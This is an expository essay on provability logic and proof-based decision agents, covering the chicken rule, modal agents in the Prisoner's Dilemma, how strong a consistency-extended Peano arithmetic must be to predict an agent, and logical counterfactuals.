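The agent that Nisan Stiennon wrote as a formula of PA can cooperate (C) or defect (D), and its chicken rule checks C first. If PA proves that the agent takes C, it takes D. Otherwise, if PA proves that it takes D, it takes C. When the rule doesn't apply, the agent takes C only if PA proves a particular payoff for each action and the payoff for C is higher. Stiennon's Lemma 1 describes what triggers the chicken rule and what the agent then does. Writing A for the agent's choice, its four parts are:

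1. PA ⊢ □(A=C) → ¬Con(PA)
2. PA ⊢ ¬Con(PA) → A=D
3. PA ⊢ □(A=D) → ¬Con(PA+1)
4. PA ⊢ (Con(PA) ∧ ¬Con(PA+1)) → A=C

Parts 1 and 3 match the results already derived for Slepnev's agent. Part 2 holds because an inconsistent PA proves everything, including that the agent takes C. For part 4, suppose PA+1 is inconsistent. PA then proves ¬Con(PA), so by part 2 it proves that the agent takes D. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that the agent takes C, so the chicken rule makes the agent take C.

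Con(PA+1) rules out both uses of the chicken rule, so the payoffs determine the agent's decision. Stiennon shows that, under this assumption, if PA can prove from the problem's code that C yields one fixed amount and D another, the agent takes C exactly when C yields more.

The agent takes C only if it finds a proof that C yields more, and otherwise takes D by default. Because of this asymmetry, Stiennon also tried the Prisoner's Dilemma with the labels swapped, so that D is the action that helps the other player. If both players take D, they get 1 each, and if both take C, they get 0. If they differ, the one who takes C gets 2 and the other gets −1. He first posted the result for this game as a conjecture and later proved it in the comments.

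His proof assumes Con(PA+1) and supposes that one player takes C. PA must then have proved that C yields more than D for that player, and only three pairs of payoffs fit:

- If C yields 0 and D yields −1, PA proves that the other player takes C. Lemma 1 rules this out.
- If C yields 2 and D yields 1, PA proves that the other player takes D. Lemma 1 rules this out too.
- If C yields 2 and D yields −1, PA proves that the players act differently. It then also proves that the other player gains by taking C, so the other player takes C.

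So whenever one player takes C, the other does too. The rest of the argument is the same as for the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. PA proves without any premise that the players act alike, and therefore that D yields 1 and C yields 0. Given Con(PA+1), PA proves no other payoffs, so both players take D.

Con(PA) alone would not be enough for this result. If PA were consistent and PA+1 were not, part 4 would make both players take C. But in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Con(PA) is enough to show that both cooperate, because there part 4 gives the same action as the payoffs do.

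### What each extra action costs

Slepnev's agent can have any finite number of actions. In the comments under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev first suggested that a proof against any action would imply that S is inconsistent, regardless of when the agent checks that action. A commenter could derive only a weaker conclusion for the second action, and Slepnev agreed he was mistaken. Each later action adds one box.

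We number the actions in the order the agent checks them, and write □ᵏ⊥ for ⊥ with k boxes in front. We claim that PA ⊢ □(A()≠k) → □ᵏ⊥. For k=1, this is the result that PA is inconsistent if it proves that the agent does not take the first action. We now suppose that the claim holds for actions 1 to k−1.

1. If □ᵏ⁻¹⊥ is false, PA has no proof against any of the earlier actions, because such a proof would imply ⊥ with k−1 boxes or fewer. The agent therefore goes on to check action k. So PA ⊢ (¬□ᵏ⁻¹⊥ ∧ □(A()≠k)) → A()=k.
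2. Suppose PA proves A()≠k. It also proves that it has done so, and by line 1 it proves ¬□ᵏ⁻¹⊥ → A()=k.
3. Together with A()≠k, this gives a proof of □ᵏ⁻¹⊥ in PA. The existence of that proof is □ᵏ⊥.

An analyst who has the axiom ¬□ᵏ⊥ can therefore rule out every use of the chicken rule by an agent with k actions. That axiom is Con(PA+(k−1)), which belongs to PA+k.

This shows that PA+k is enough, but not that it is necessary. Logicians can answer both questions at once using a method for evaluating formulas about provability.

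### Evaluating formulas by levels

The method applies to closed formulas, which contain only ⊥, boxes and connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". It evaluates each formula at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. One can think of level n as the case in which PA+n is the first inconsistent system in the tower. At level 0, PA is inconsistent. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, as in part 4 of Stiennon's lemma. If PA is sound, none of these cases holds, but PA cannot disprove any of them.

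The connectives work in the usual way at each level, and ⊥ is always false. The rule for the box is that □φ holds at level n exactly when φ holds at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed formula holds there, as it should if PA is inconsistent. The reasons for the rule at other levels are:

- At level n, PA+n is inconsistent, which means that PA proves □ⁿ⊥. PA therefore proves that one of the levels below n is the real case. If φ holds at all of them, PA proves φ.
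- Suppose φ fails at some lower level m, but PA proves φ. PA then proves that level m is not the real case, so it proves □(□ᵐ⊥) → □ᵐ⊥. By Löb's theorem it proves □ᵐ⊥, which makes PA+m inconsistent. But at level n every system before PA+n is consistent, so PA does not prove φ.

By this rule, □⊥ holds only at level 0, □□⊥ holds at levels 0 and 1, and in general □ᵏ⊥ holds at the levels below k. The axioms of PA+n rule out exactly the levels below n. PA+n therefore proves a closed formula exactly when the formula holds at every level from n upwards.

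The levels are a simple example of a Kripke frame, a structure used to interpret modal logic (the logic of operators such as "necessarily" and "provably"). As the tutorial *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* explains, a Kripke frame consists of possible worlds and a relation specifying which worlds are visible from which. A boxed formula holds at a world if the formula inside the box holds at every world visible from it. Here the worlds form a single line, and the worlds visible from each one are all those below it. More complicated frames make no difference for closed formulas about provability, because the only relevant property of a world is the length of the longest descending chain that starts from it.

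### The Newcomb agent, level by level

To apply the method to Slepnev's agent, one first has to express the agent's behaviour in terms of boxes. *From halting oracles to modal logic* gives a general recipe for agents with finitely many actions and outcomes. The recipe is to list every pattern of provable and unprovable sentences that the agent might find, and then work out which action the code takes for each.

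Slepnev's agent considers infinitely many possible payoffs, but Newcomb's problem lets one avoid this complication. As in Slepnev's proof, an agent that gets past the chicken rule finds the correct payoffs and takes action 1. Its choice therefore depends only on whether PA proves A()≠1 or A()≠2. If the agent checks action 1 first,

A()=1 ↔ □(A()≠1) ∨ ¬□(A()≠2).

The following table is calculated directly from the agent's code and the rule for the box, and does not come from Slepnev's or Stiennon's posts.

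| Level | Agent that checks action 1 first | Agent that checks action 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes 1 (chicken rule) | Takes 2 (chicken rule) |
| 1 | Takes 2 (chicken rule) | Takes 1 (chicken rule) |
| 2 and above | Takes 1 (payoffs) | Takes 1 (payoffs) |

At level 0, every boxed formula holds, so the chicken rule makes each agent take the action it checks first. At level 1, a boxed formula holds exactly when the formula inside the box holds at level 0. The first agent takes action 1 at level 0, so at level 1 □(A()≠2) holds and □(A()≠1) does not, and the rule makes this agent take action 2. The second agent takes action 2 at level 0 and action 1 at level 1.

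For every level from 2 up, the lower levels include one where the agent takes action 1 and one where it takes action 2. So neither □(A()≠1) nor □(A()≠2) holds, and the agent compares payoffs and takes action 1.

PA+2 proves A()=1 for the agent that checks action 1 first. PA+1 does not, because that agent takes action 2 at level 1. PA+1 is enough for the agent that checks action 2 first. Both agents take action 1 in reality, but an analyst needs one more consistency axiom to prove it for the first agent.

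However, PA+1 does not prove why the second agent takes action 1. At level 1 the agent takes it because of the chicken rule, and only from level 2 on does it do so because of the payoffs. To prove that the agent chooses the closed box because its payoff is higher, the analyst needs PA+2 here too.

Each agent's choice is also equivalent to a closed formula. For the first agent, A()=1 is equivalent to □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥, so the agent takes only the closed box if PA is inconsistent or PA+1 is consistent. For the second, A()=1 is equivalent to Con(PA), an equivalence familiar from Gödel's proof. If the agent checks action 2 first, its code makes A()=1 equivalent to ¬□(A()=1), so A()=1 is equivalent to its own unprovability, like Gödel's sentence G.

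The calculation extends to k actions if PA proves a fixed payoff for each and one action has the highest payoff. The agent takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and so on up to action k at level k−1. From level k on, every action has occurred at some lower level, so the chicken rule never applies and the agent takes the best action. The analyst therefore needs PA+k to prove the agent's choice, or PA+(k−1) if the agent checks the best action last.

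This also answers a question from the comments on Slepnev's post. A commenter had worked out what the agent does when S is consistent and S+Con(S) is inconsistent, but said he didn't know how to handle more than two actions. Such an S corresponds to level 1, so the agent takes the second action it checks, however many actions there are.

### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to a whole class of programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which they call modal agents. A modal agent X has a formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

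[X(Z)=C] ↔ φ([Z(X)=C], [Z(Y₁)=C], …, [Z(Yₙ)=C]).

X decides based on what PA can prove about how Z treats X and the simpler agents. Every statement about Z's behaviour in φ must appear inside a box. Each modal agent also has a rank, and the agents on its list must have lower ranks. This prevents two agents from each depending on how opponents treat the other.

FairBot has the formula □[Z(FB)=C] and an empty list, so its rank is 0. PrudentBot has rank 1. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot:

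[PB(Z)=C] ↔ □[Z(PB)=C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [Z(DB)=D]).

The second condition lets PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot, which would cooperate with it anyway.

A program can compute any match between two modal agents as follows:

1. Write down the formula for each player's action, together with the formulas for any matches against simpler agents that these refer to.
2. At level 0, treat every boxed formula as true and compute all the actions.
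3. At each new level, keep a boxed formula true only if it was true at the previous level and the formula inside the box held there. Then compute the actions again.
4. Stop when no boxed formula changes from one level to the next.

The actions at each level depend only on lower levels, because every statement about an opponent is inside a box. A boxed formula can change only once, from true to false, so if the calculation involves b boxed formulas, nothing can change after level b. Both players' actions therefore remain the same from some level n on, and PA+n proves what they are.

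The procedure gives these results for some of the matches that Barasz and colleagues discuss. The actions are those of the program named first.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Weakest system that proves the final action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | PA |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | PA+1 |
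| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | PA+2 |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | PA |

Barasz and colleagues use PA+1 to prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+2 to prove that it defects against CooperateBot. The table shows that neither proof could use a weaker system in the tower.

It also shows why PrudentBot must use PA+1 in its second condition. If it used only PA, it would need □[Z(DB)=D] instead. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so this formula fails for FairBot from level 1 on, and PrudentBot would defect against it. Two copies of the modified PrudentBot would defect against each other for the same reason. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* reports that its author overlooked this kind of problem at first. The author had not tried the tutorial's version of FairBot against DefectBot, and was surprised that proving FairBot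 defects requires assuming consistency.

The levels show that this version, the "Payorian" FairBot, always acts as FairBot does, though its formula looks different. It cooperates if PA proves that a proof of its own cooperation would imply that its opponent cooperates. Both programs cooperate at level 0, and the Payorian version keeps cooperating through the first level at which its opponent defects. It has cooperated at every earlier level, so □[it cooperates] holds at that level, and "if □[it cooperates], then the opponent cooperates" is false there. It therefore defects at every later level, as FairBot does.

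### Why the result applies to actual programs

The level method evaluates formulas, but the analyst wants to know about programs. Provability logic, the modal logic in which □ means "PA proves", connects the two. Logicians have studied it since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. *A primer on provability logic*, a post on the results that researchers use to study modal agents, explains that this logic proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form.

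When two modal agents meet, substituting one player's formula into the other's gives an equation with the first player's action, p, on both sides. For FairBot against itself, the equation is p ↔ □□p. A fixed point is a formula that satisfies such an equation. Here the fixed points are the formulas that are always true, which agrees with the table.

If p appears only inside boxes, a fixed point always exists, and any two fixed points are provably equivalent. Without boxes, neither is guaranteed. For example, no formula satisfies p ↔ ¬p, while every formula satisfies p ↔ p. If a program that ran its opponent and copied the result met a copy of itself, the resulting equation would be like p ↔ p and would not determine what the program does.

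Barasz and colleagues use these facts to construct a closed formula ψ for any match, starting with the matches between agents of lowest rank. PA can prove from the programs' definitions that the sentence "X cooperates with Y" satisfies the same equation as ψ and, because fixed points are unique, that the sentence is equivalent to ψ. The outcome of a match therefore depends only on the players' modal formulas, not on the programming language or the details of the code.

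Some simple programs aren't modal agents, so the level method doesn't apply to them. One example is the program that cooperates only with exact copies of its own code. It can treat two opponents differently even if PA proves that they always act alike, and Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent never does this.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes the outcome of a match, and their group used it to check the examples in their paper. *A primer on provability logic* notes that deciding what provability logic proves is PSPACE-complete in general, which makes it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The program was still fast enough for these examples. Matches are also easier than the general case because they lead to closed formulas. The number of levels to compute is at most one more than the number of boxed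 formulas, and each level requires only a pass through those formulas.

### Agents that wait

Every match between modal agents has some PA+n that settles it, but n can be as large as one likes. Barasz and colleagues define an agent called WaitFairBot_K for each number K:

[WFB_K(X)=C] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WFB_K)=C]).

The agent cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. The consistency condition fails at levels 0 to K, so the agent defects against everyone there. At any level n above K, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates at every level from K to n−1.

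Barasz and colleagues introduced the WaitFairBot_K agents to show that no modal agent can do well against every opponent. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They left out the proof because it was too long for the paper, but there is a short argument using the levels.

Suppose X defects against DefectBot from level n on, and K is at least n. X's action at level K depends only on lower levels, where WaitFairBot_K acts exactly like DefectBot, so X defects at level K as it would against DefectBot. WaitFairBot_K's condition for cooperating is therefore never met, and it defects at every level. It even defects against a copy of itself, since it is also a modal agent that defects against DefectBot.

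The same difficulty arises even with the simplest possible opponent. Against CooperateBot, WaitFairBot_K defects at levels 0 to K and cooperates from level K+1 on. PA+(K+1) proves that it cooperates, but PA+K does not. If an analyst decides in advance to use PA+n, that system cannot settle whether WaitFairBot_n cooperates with CooperateBot, although PA+(n+1) can.

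## Is any one system strong enough for every agent?

An analyst can avoid choosing a particular PA+n by accepting the axioms of every PA+n at once. The resulting system is called PA+ω, where ω is the first infinite ordinal, the position just after all the finite numbers. A comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* points out that a strong enough consistency axiom decides any given modal formula. PA+ω has all of these consistency axioms, so it decides the outcome of every match between modal agents.

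No single system is strong enough for every agent that searches for proofs. Let T be any sound system that contains PA and whose theorems a program can list. Consider an agent with two actions that uses only the chicken rule. It takes action 1 if T proves A()=2, and otherwise takes action 2.

1. Suppose T proves A()=2. The agent then takes action 1, so T has proved something false.
2. Suppose T proves A()=1. Since T is sound, the agent does take action 1. It does so only if T proves A()=2, which step 1 has ruled out.
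3. So T proves neither sentence. The agent's search fails, and it takes action 2.

T plus the axiom Con(T) can prove this result, because A()=2 is equivalent to its own unprovability in T, and therefore to Con(T). Two consistency axioms are enough to analyse Slepnev's full agent, whether it searches T or PA.

For every agent in this family, therefore, some stronger system settles what the agent does, but no single system does this for all of them. ZFC settles what the agent does when T is PA or any PA+n, but not when T is ZFC. ZFC+Con(ZFC) settles that case, but not the case where T is ZFC+Con(ZFC) itself.

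If the agent searches S, the remedy is to add Con(S) to S, but this rule cannot be built into a single consistent system whose axioms a program can list. Adding Con(S) to PA for every S that a program can list would produce an inconsistent system, because some of those systems are inconsistent and PA can prove that they are. Adding Con(S) only for the consistent ones would give a sound system that settles every agent in the family, but no program could list its axioms, because no program can pick out exactly the consistent systems.

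### PA+100 as a predictor

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that a fixed system can fail to predict even an agent that uses only much weaker systems, when the fixed system is part of the agent's situation.

Modal UDT is a version of Slepnev's agent with finitely many actions and payoffs. It goes through the payoffs from best to worst, checks each action for each payoff, and takes the first action that provably leads to the payoff under consideration. The escalating version uses PA+1 for its first search, PA+2 for its second, and so on, so each search can rely on the consistency of the systems that earlier searches used.

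With two actions and three payoffs, the agent makes at most six searches and never uses a system stronger than PA+6. The post examines a colleague's conjecture about environments where the payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and of what PA+100 proves about that action. Both parts of the conjecture are false, namely that PA+100 correctly predicts what the agent does and that the agent takes the action that pays best if the prediction is correct.

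The first counterexample works like this, with actions a and b:

```
def U():
    if A() == a:
        if PA+100 proves "A() = b":
            return 10
        return 0
    return 5
```

Action b always pays 5, and action a pays 10 only if PA+100 wrongly predicts b. Assuming that PA+100 is sound, the agent's searches go as follows:

1. In PA+1, it looks for a proof of A()=a → U()=10. If it found one, it would take a and get 10. PA+100 would then have proved A()=b, which would be false. So this search fails.
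2. In PA+2, it looks for a proof of A()=b → U()=10. Since b pays 5, such a proof would also give a proof of A()≠b. But the agent would take b on finding it, so PA+2 would be unsound. This search fails too.
3. In PA+3, it looks for a proof of A()=a → U()=5. Action a never pays 5, so this search fails for the same reason.
4. In PA+4, it looks for a proof of A()=b → U()=5. This follows directly from the code, so the agent takes b and gets 5.

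PA+100 does not prove that the agent takes b. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent PA+100 has a model in which PA+100 is inconsistent. In that model, PA+100 proves everything, including A()=b. PA can verify any successful search, so in the model PA+1 proves that PA+100 proves A()=b. The code then implies that a pays 10, so the agent's first search succeeds in this model and the agent takes a. A theorem of PA+100 must hold in all its models, so A()=b is not a theorem. A()=a is not a theorem either, because it is false, so the predictor makes no prediction.

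The post does not work out which system would settle the agent's action, but the level method gives the answer. At level n, PA+m proves a formula exactly when the formula holds at every level from m to n−1. If n is m or lower, there are no such levels, so PA+m proves everything. Applying this to the code gives:

| Level | Search that succeeds | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | First | a | 10 |
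| 101 | First | a | 0 |
| 102 | Second | b | 5 |
| 103 and above | Fourth | b | 5 |

At level 101, PA+100 no longer proves A()=b, because the agent takes a at level 100. Action a therefore yields 0 at level 101, so the first search fails from level 102 on. The second search succeeds at level 102 only because the agent has not taken b at any lower level, which makes "if the agent takes b, it gets 10" trivially true at all those levels.

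PA+102 is therefore the weakest system in the tower that proves the agent takes b. An analyst needs PA+103 to also prove that the agent takes b because b provably yields 5.

Giving the predictor PA+102 would not help. The predictor is part of U, so changing its system changes the agent's problem, and PA+104 would then be the weakest system that proves which action the agent takes. In general, if the predictor uses PA+m, with m at least 2, the analyst needs PA+(m+2). The analyst can prove what the agent does because U doesn't refer to the analyst's system.

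### When the prediction is correct

The second counterexample swaps the payoffs 10 and 0. Action a now yields 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes b, and b still yields 5.

The first search again looks for a proof in PA+1 that a leads to 10. If it found one, PA+1 could verify this and prove A()=a. PA+1 would then prove that PA+100 does not prove A()=b, and therefore that PA+100 is consistent. PA+1 cannot prove this, so the search fails. The second and third searches fail as before, and the fourth leads the agent to take b and get 5.

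An agent that always takes a gets 10. PA proves that this agent takes a, so PA+100, if consistent, does not prove that it takes b.

This time PA+100 predicts the escalating agent correctly. The level method gives a at levels 0, 1 and 3, and b at level 2 and every level from 4 on, so even PA+4 proves that the agent takes b. The agent does badly because its searches use systems too weak to prove that the predictor is consistent.

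A commenter under the post considered another pair of environments. One gives the payoff if PA+100 proves that the agent takes a, and the other gives it if PA+100 proves that the agent takes b. The level method shows that a modal agent, which can only use what is provable about its action and payoff, cannot win in both. The commenter thought that an agent could do so by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. But both environments give the payoff at every level up to 100, because PA+100 proves everything there. The agent cannot distinguish them at those levels, so it takes the same action at level 100 in both, and PA+100 can then prove at most one of the two required sentences.

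### Adding every true Π1 sentence

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests getting a predictor that is always right by adding all true sentences of a simple logical form to PA. The simplest useful choice is the Π1 sentences, which state that every number has some property a program can check. For example, "No number codes a proof of φ in S" is a Π1 sentence if a program can list the theorems of S.

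PA already proves that each successful search succeeds, and the new axioms include the statement that each failed search fails. The extended system can therefore prove how every such search turns out, and what any agent that decides by finitely many searches does.

This remains true if the predictor in U uses the extended system. The agent still searches only PA+1 to PA+6, so the predictor can prove how each search turns out. The first part of the conjecture then holds, but the second still fails. In the environment with the payoffs swapped, the agent's first search could succeed only if PA+1 proved that the new predictor's system was consistent. PA+1 cannot prove this, so the agent still takes b and gets 5.

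No program can list the new axioms. "This program never halts" is a Π1 sentence, so a list of all true Π1 sentences would solve the halting problem. The predictor therefore needs an oracle. An agent with a more powerful oracle could search for proofs in the extended system and apply the chicken rule to them, and the extended system would then be unable to prove what the agent does.

### Actions that no PA+n decides

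Some agents behave in ways that are easy to describe but undecidable in every PA+n. Barasz and colleagues mention that such agents can be written, and give the consistency of PA+ω as an example of a statement one could depend on. Suppose an agent cooperates exactly when PA+ω is consistent. If PA is sound, the agent cooperates. If some PA+n proved that it cooperates, PA+ω would prove it too, and would therefore prove its own consistency. No PA+n proves that the agent defects, since that is false.

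The level method gives the wrong answer here. At every level, some PA+n is inconsistent, so PA+ω is too, and the method therefore predicts that the agent defects at every level. The method doesn't apply because the consistency of PA+ω is not equivalent to any closed formula.

Adding Con(PA+ω) to PA+ω gives PA+(ω+1), which proves that the agent cooperates. One can then add Con(PA+(ω+1)), and so on. Alan Turing introduced these longer sequences in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939.

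Con(PA+ω) has to describe an infinite list of added axioms, and can do so only by referring to a program that generates them. PA may be unable to prove that two programs generate the same axioms, even when they do. As *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes, the properties of the systems from ω onward depend heavily on the notation used for the infinite ordinals.

### Turing's theorem and its limits

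Turing used this freedom to prove that for every true Π1 sentence θ, there is a version of PA+(ω+1) that proves θ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* explains the trick and points out that an unusual description of PA's axioms would achieve the same result. Suppose θ states that every number has the property P. A program lists the axioms of PA while checking whether 0, 1, 2 and so on have P. If it finds a number without P, it adds 0=1 to the list.

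1. If θ is true, the program never adds 0=1, so it lists exactly the axioms of PA.
2. If θ is false, the program adds 0=1, so the system it lists is inconsistent.
3. PA can prove step 2 from the program's code. PA therefore proves that if the listed system is consistent, θ is true.
4. Adding the axiom that the listed system is consistent gives a system that proves θ.

Turing's construction uses a similar program to list the stages of the tower. If the program finds a counterexample to θ, it jumps to a stage that has the consistency of the whole union as an axiom. The union would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. The proof does not use the earlier consistency axioms. The construction goes as far as ω+1 only because ω is the first stage at which one can introduce an unusual description.

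The theorem applies to the agent that takes action 1 if ZFC proves A()=2, and action 2 otherwise. "ZFC does not prove A()=2" is a Π1 sentence, so if ZFC is sound, some version of PA+(ω+1) proves that the agent takes action 2. This is surprising because ZFC is far stronger than PA but cannot prove that the agent takes action 2.

But an analyst can't use this result to find out what the agent does. To know that the program lists the right axioms, the analyst must already know that ZFC does not prove A()=2. The same method applied to a false sentence gives an inconsistent system, and the analyst can't tell which case applies without knowing whether the sentence is true. For this reason, *Truth and Turing* calls the apparent insight into mathematical knowledge "illusory".

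No single version works for every sentence either. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out that such a version would be a consistent system whose axioms a program can list, and that it would prove every true Π1 sentence. One of those sentences states that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system can't prove it.

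### Stronger steps

Turing also hoped to prove Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that…", such as "this program halts on every input". For these he used a stronger step than adding a consistency statement. The general version of this step, called local reflection, adds □φ→φ for every sentence φ, where □φ means that φ is provable in the previous system.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that repeatedly adding local reflection to PA is still not enough. However long one continues, every theorem follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences. Suppose this holds for one system in the sequence, and consider the axiom □φ→φ added at the next step. If the system doesn't prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence, and the axiom follows from it. If the system does prove φ, then φ follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences, and so does the axiom. Some true Π2 sentences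 don't follow from PA and the true Π1 sentences, so no system in the sequence proves them.

In 1962, Solomon Feferman replaced local reflection with uniform reflection, which covers formulas with a variable: for every number x, if the system proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true. He showed that for every true sentence of arithmetic, some sequence of these steps leads to a system that proves it. His proof is much harder than Turing's. Recognising a suitable sequence is again at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that Feferman also found single paths along which the systems together prove every arithmetical truth. These paths are far too complex for any program to follow.

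The length of such a sequence is therefore a poor measure of how hard a sentence is to prove. Pakhomov and colleagues show that ω+1 steps of uniform reflection are enough to prove any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", given a suitable description of the steps. They regard Feferman's upper bound on the number of steps as a negative result, because it means length alone cannot measure a sentence's strength. Length does reflect strength when the ordinals are given natural descriptions. In the finite tower, the number of consistency axioms measures how strong a system the analyst needs for a given agent. Beyond ω, the corresponding number is informative only if the description of the axioms does not already contain the answer.

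## Can the agent and the analyst disagree about the action not taken?

An analyst who has proved what an agent does may also want to know whether it chose well. That depends on what the other action would have led to, which is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. But the agent's code already determines its action, so the premise "the agent takes the other action" contradicts the code. Soares and Fallenstein call a counterfactual with a logically impossible premise a counterpossible, and argue that agents embedded in their environments need a decision theory that can handle counterpossibles.

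### A conjecture about short proofs

Scott Garrabrant put forward a partial account after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose φ→ψ has a much shorter proof than φ→¬ψ. Garrabrant's informal conjecture was that ψ is then a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ. Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, which *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents in this form:

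```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA is consistent:
            return 10
        return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

Action 2 always pays 5, so the agent only has to find out whether action 1 pays 10. PA proves that it pays 0. To show this, let R be PA with the extra axiom "A()=1 and U()≠0". One can reason in R as follows:

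1. The agent takes action 1 and does not get 0, so by U's code PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1, so by A's code PA proves A()=1 → U()=10.
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA also proves A()=1, and therefore U()=10.
4. PA therefore proves R's extra axiom. Since PA is consistent, it does not refute that axiom, so R is consistent.

R proves its own consistency, so R is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA therefore refutes the extra axiom, which means PA ⊢ A()=1 → U()=0.

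If the agent took action 1, PA would also have proved A()=1 → U()=10. Together, the two conditionals would imply A()≠1, which would be false. So if PA is sound, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

The level method gives the same result and shows where the utility of 0 comes from. At level 0, PA is inconsistent, so the agent's search succeeds and action 1 yields a utility of 0. That makes A()=1 → U()=10 false at level 0, so the search fails at every later level and the agent takes action 2. The agent therefore takes action 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent, and PA+1 proves that it takes action 2.

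If PA is consistent, it has no proof of A()=1 → U()=10, so by the conjecture a payoff of 0 is the genuine consequence of taking action 1. The inconsistency of PA is then also a genuine consequence, by U's code. Both seem wrong to Eisenstat, who would expect the agent to get 10 and PA to remain consistent. Someone less sure might give each payoff some probability, but the conjecture makes 0, the less plausible payoff, certain.

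The conjecture compares two proofs, but here only one exists. Eisenstat addresses this by limiting the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The argument that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove A()=1 → U()=10, because checking the whole search shows that A()≠1. But that proof must be longer than n, because the agent would have acted on a shorter one.

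*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to it as well. *Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless used proof length to define what happens in impossible worlds. This definition gives definite answers, but the conjecture's failure is a reason to doubt that they match what people mean by "would have".

### What exactly the two disagree about

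An analyst working in PA+1 can't contradict PA's theorem, because PA+1 proves it too. PA+1 also proves A()≠1, and therefore proves A()=1 → U()=10. Both conditionals are true, so the disagreement is not between two theorems about A.

The analyst concludes that action 1 would have yielded 10 by replacing the call to A in U's code with the number 1, while keeping the assumption that PA is consistent. PA+1 proves that the resulting program returns 10. This theorem is about a different program from U, and no theorem of PA contradicts it.

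Step 2 of the derivation in R instead infers from the agent's action that the agent's search succeeded. Eisenstat calls this causally backwards, because the search causes the action. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their causal links, one works out the effect of an intervention by first cutting the links into the variable being changed, so that only the effects of that variable can change with it. Eisenstat's example shows that logic lacks a good equivalent of this cut.

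In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Benja Fallenstein distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. An agent deciding whether to do X uses a first-person counterfactual when it considers what would happen if it did X. Someone who asks whether another agent should have done X uses a third-person counterfactual. One can turn either kind into the other, for example by writing an agent that chooses according to a given third-person account.

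Third-person counterfactuals can be physical or logical. A physical one asks whether a different program in the agent's place would have done better. A logical one asks whether the same agent would have done better with a different action. The analyst's figure of 10 comes from a physical counterfactual. Fallenstein regards the logical question as the one that really matters, though it is harder to analyse, and proposes a definition: action i leads to outcome j if PA proves "if the agent takes i, the outcome is j" and PA does not prove that the agent won't take i. There are three cases:

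- PA does not rule out action i and proves exactly one outcome for it. The action leads to that outcome.
- PA proves that the agent won't take i. The definition then gives no answer, because no model of PA contains the action.
- PA proves no outcome for i. The definition again gives no answer, because different models of PA contain different outcomes.

When every action falls under the first case, Fallenstein proves that modal UDT takes the action with the best outcome by this definition.

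Eisenstat's agent falls under the first case too. If PA is consistent, it does not prove A()≠1, and the only payoff it proves for action 1 is 0. So by Fallenstein's definition, the agent was right to take action 2.

Replacing PA with PA+1 in the definition doesn't give the analyst's answer either, because PA+1 proves A()≠1 and the definition then gives no answer for action 1. A comment under Fallenstein's post suggests allowing any true formula about provability as an extra premise. But the agent takes action 1 only at level 0, so a premise that rules out level 0 leaves no answer, and one that allows it still gives the answer 0. The analyst can use a stronger system to work out what the agent does, but has to change the program to conclude that action 1 would have yielded 10.

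### Hard-wired programs that do better

One can also judge an agent by comparing it with much simpler programs. Let M be modal UDT searching PA, with two actions. M's "evil" decision problem gives 10 to any program whose action differs from M's action on this same problem, and 5 to any program whose action matches it. M always matches itself, so it gets 5.

By the level method, M takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and action 1 from level 2 on. So M actually takes action 1, and a program hard-wired to take action 2 gets 10.

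A stronger system is enough to win this problem. PA+2 proves that M takes action 1, so modal UDT searching PA+2 takes action 2 and gets 10. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves more generally that, on a fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal agent if its system can prove what the rival does and gets.

But the agent that searches PA+2 also loses to a hard-wired program on its own evil problem. An analyst needs PA+4 to prove which action that problem rewards. Having the agent search PA+4 instead doesn't solve this, because the new agent has its own evil problem, which an analyst needs PA+6 to settle.

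The evil problem counts against M only if we use physical counterfactuals. If M itself had taken action 2, its action would still have matched M's, and it would still have received 5.

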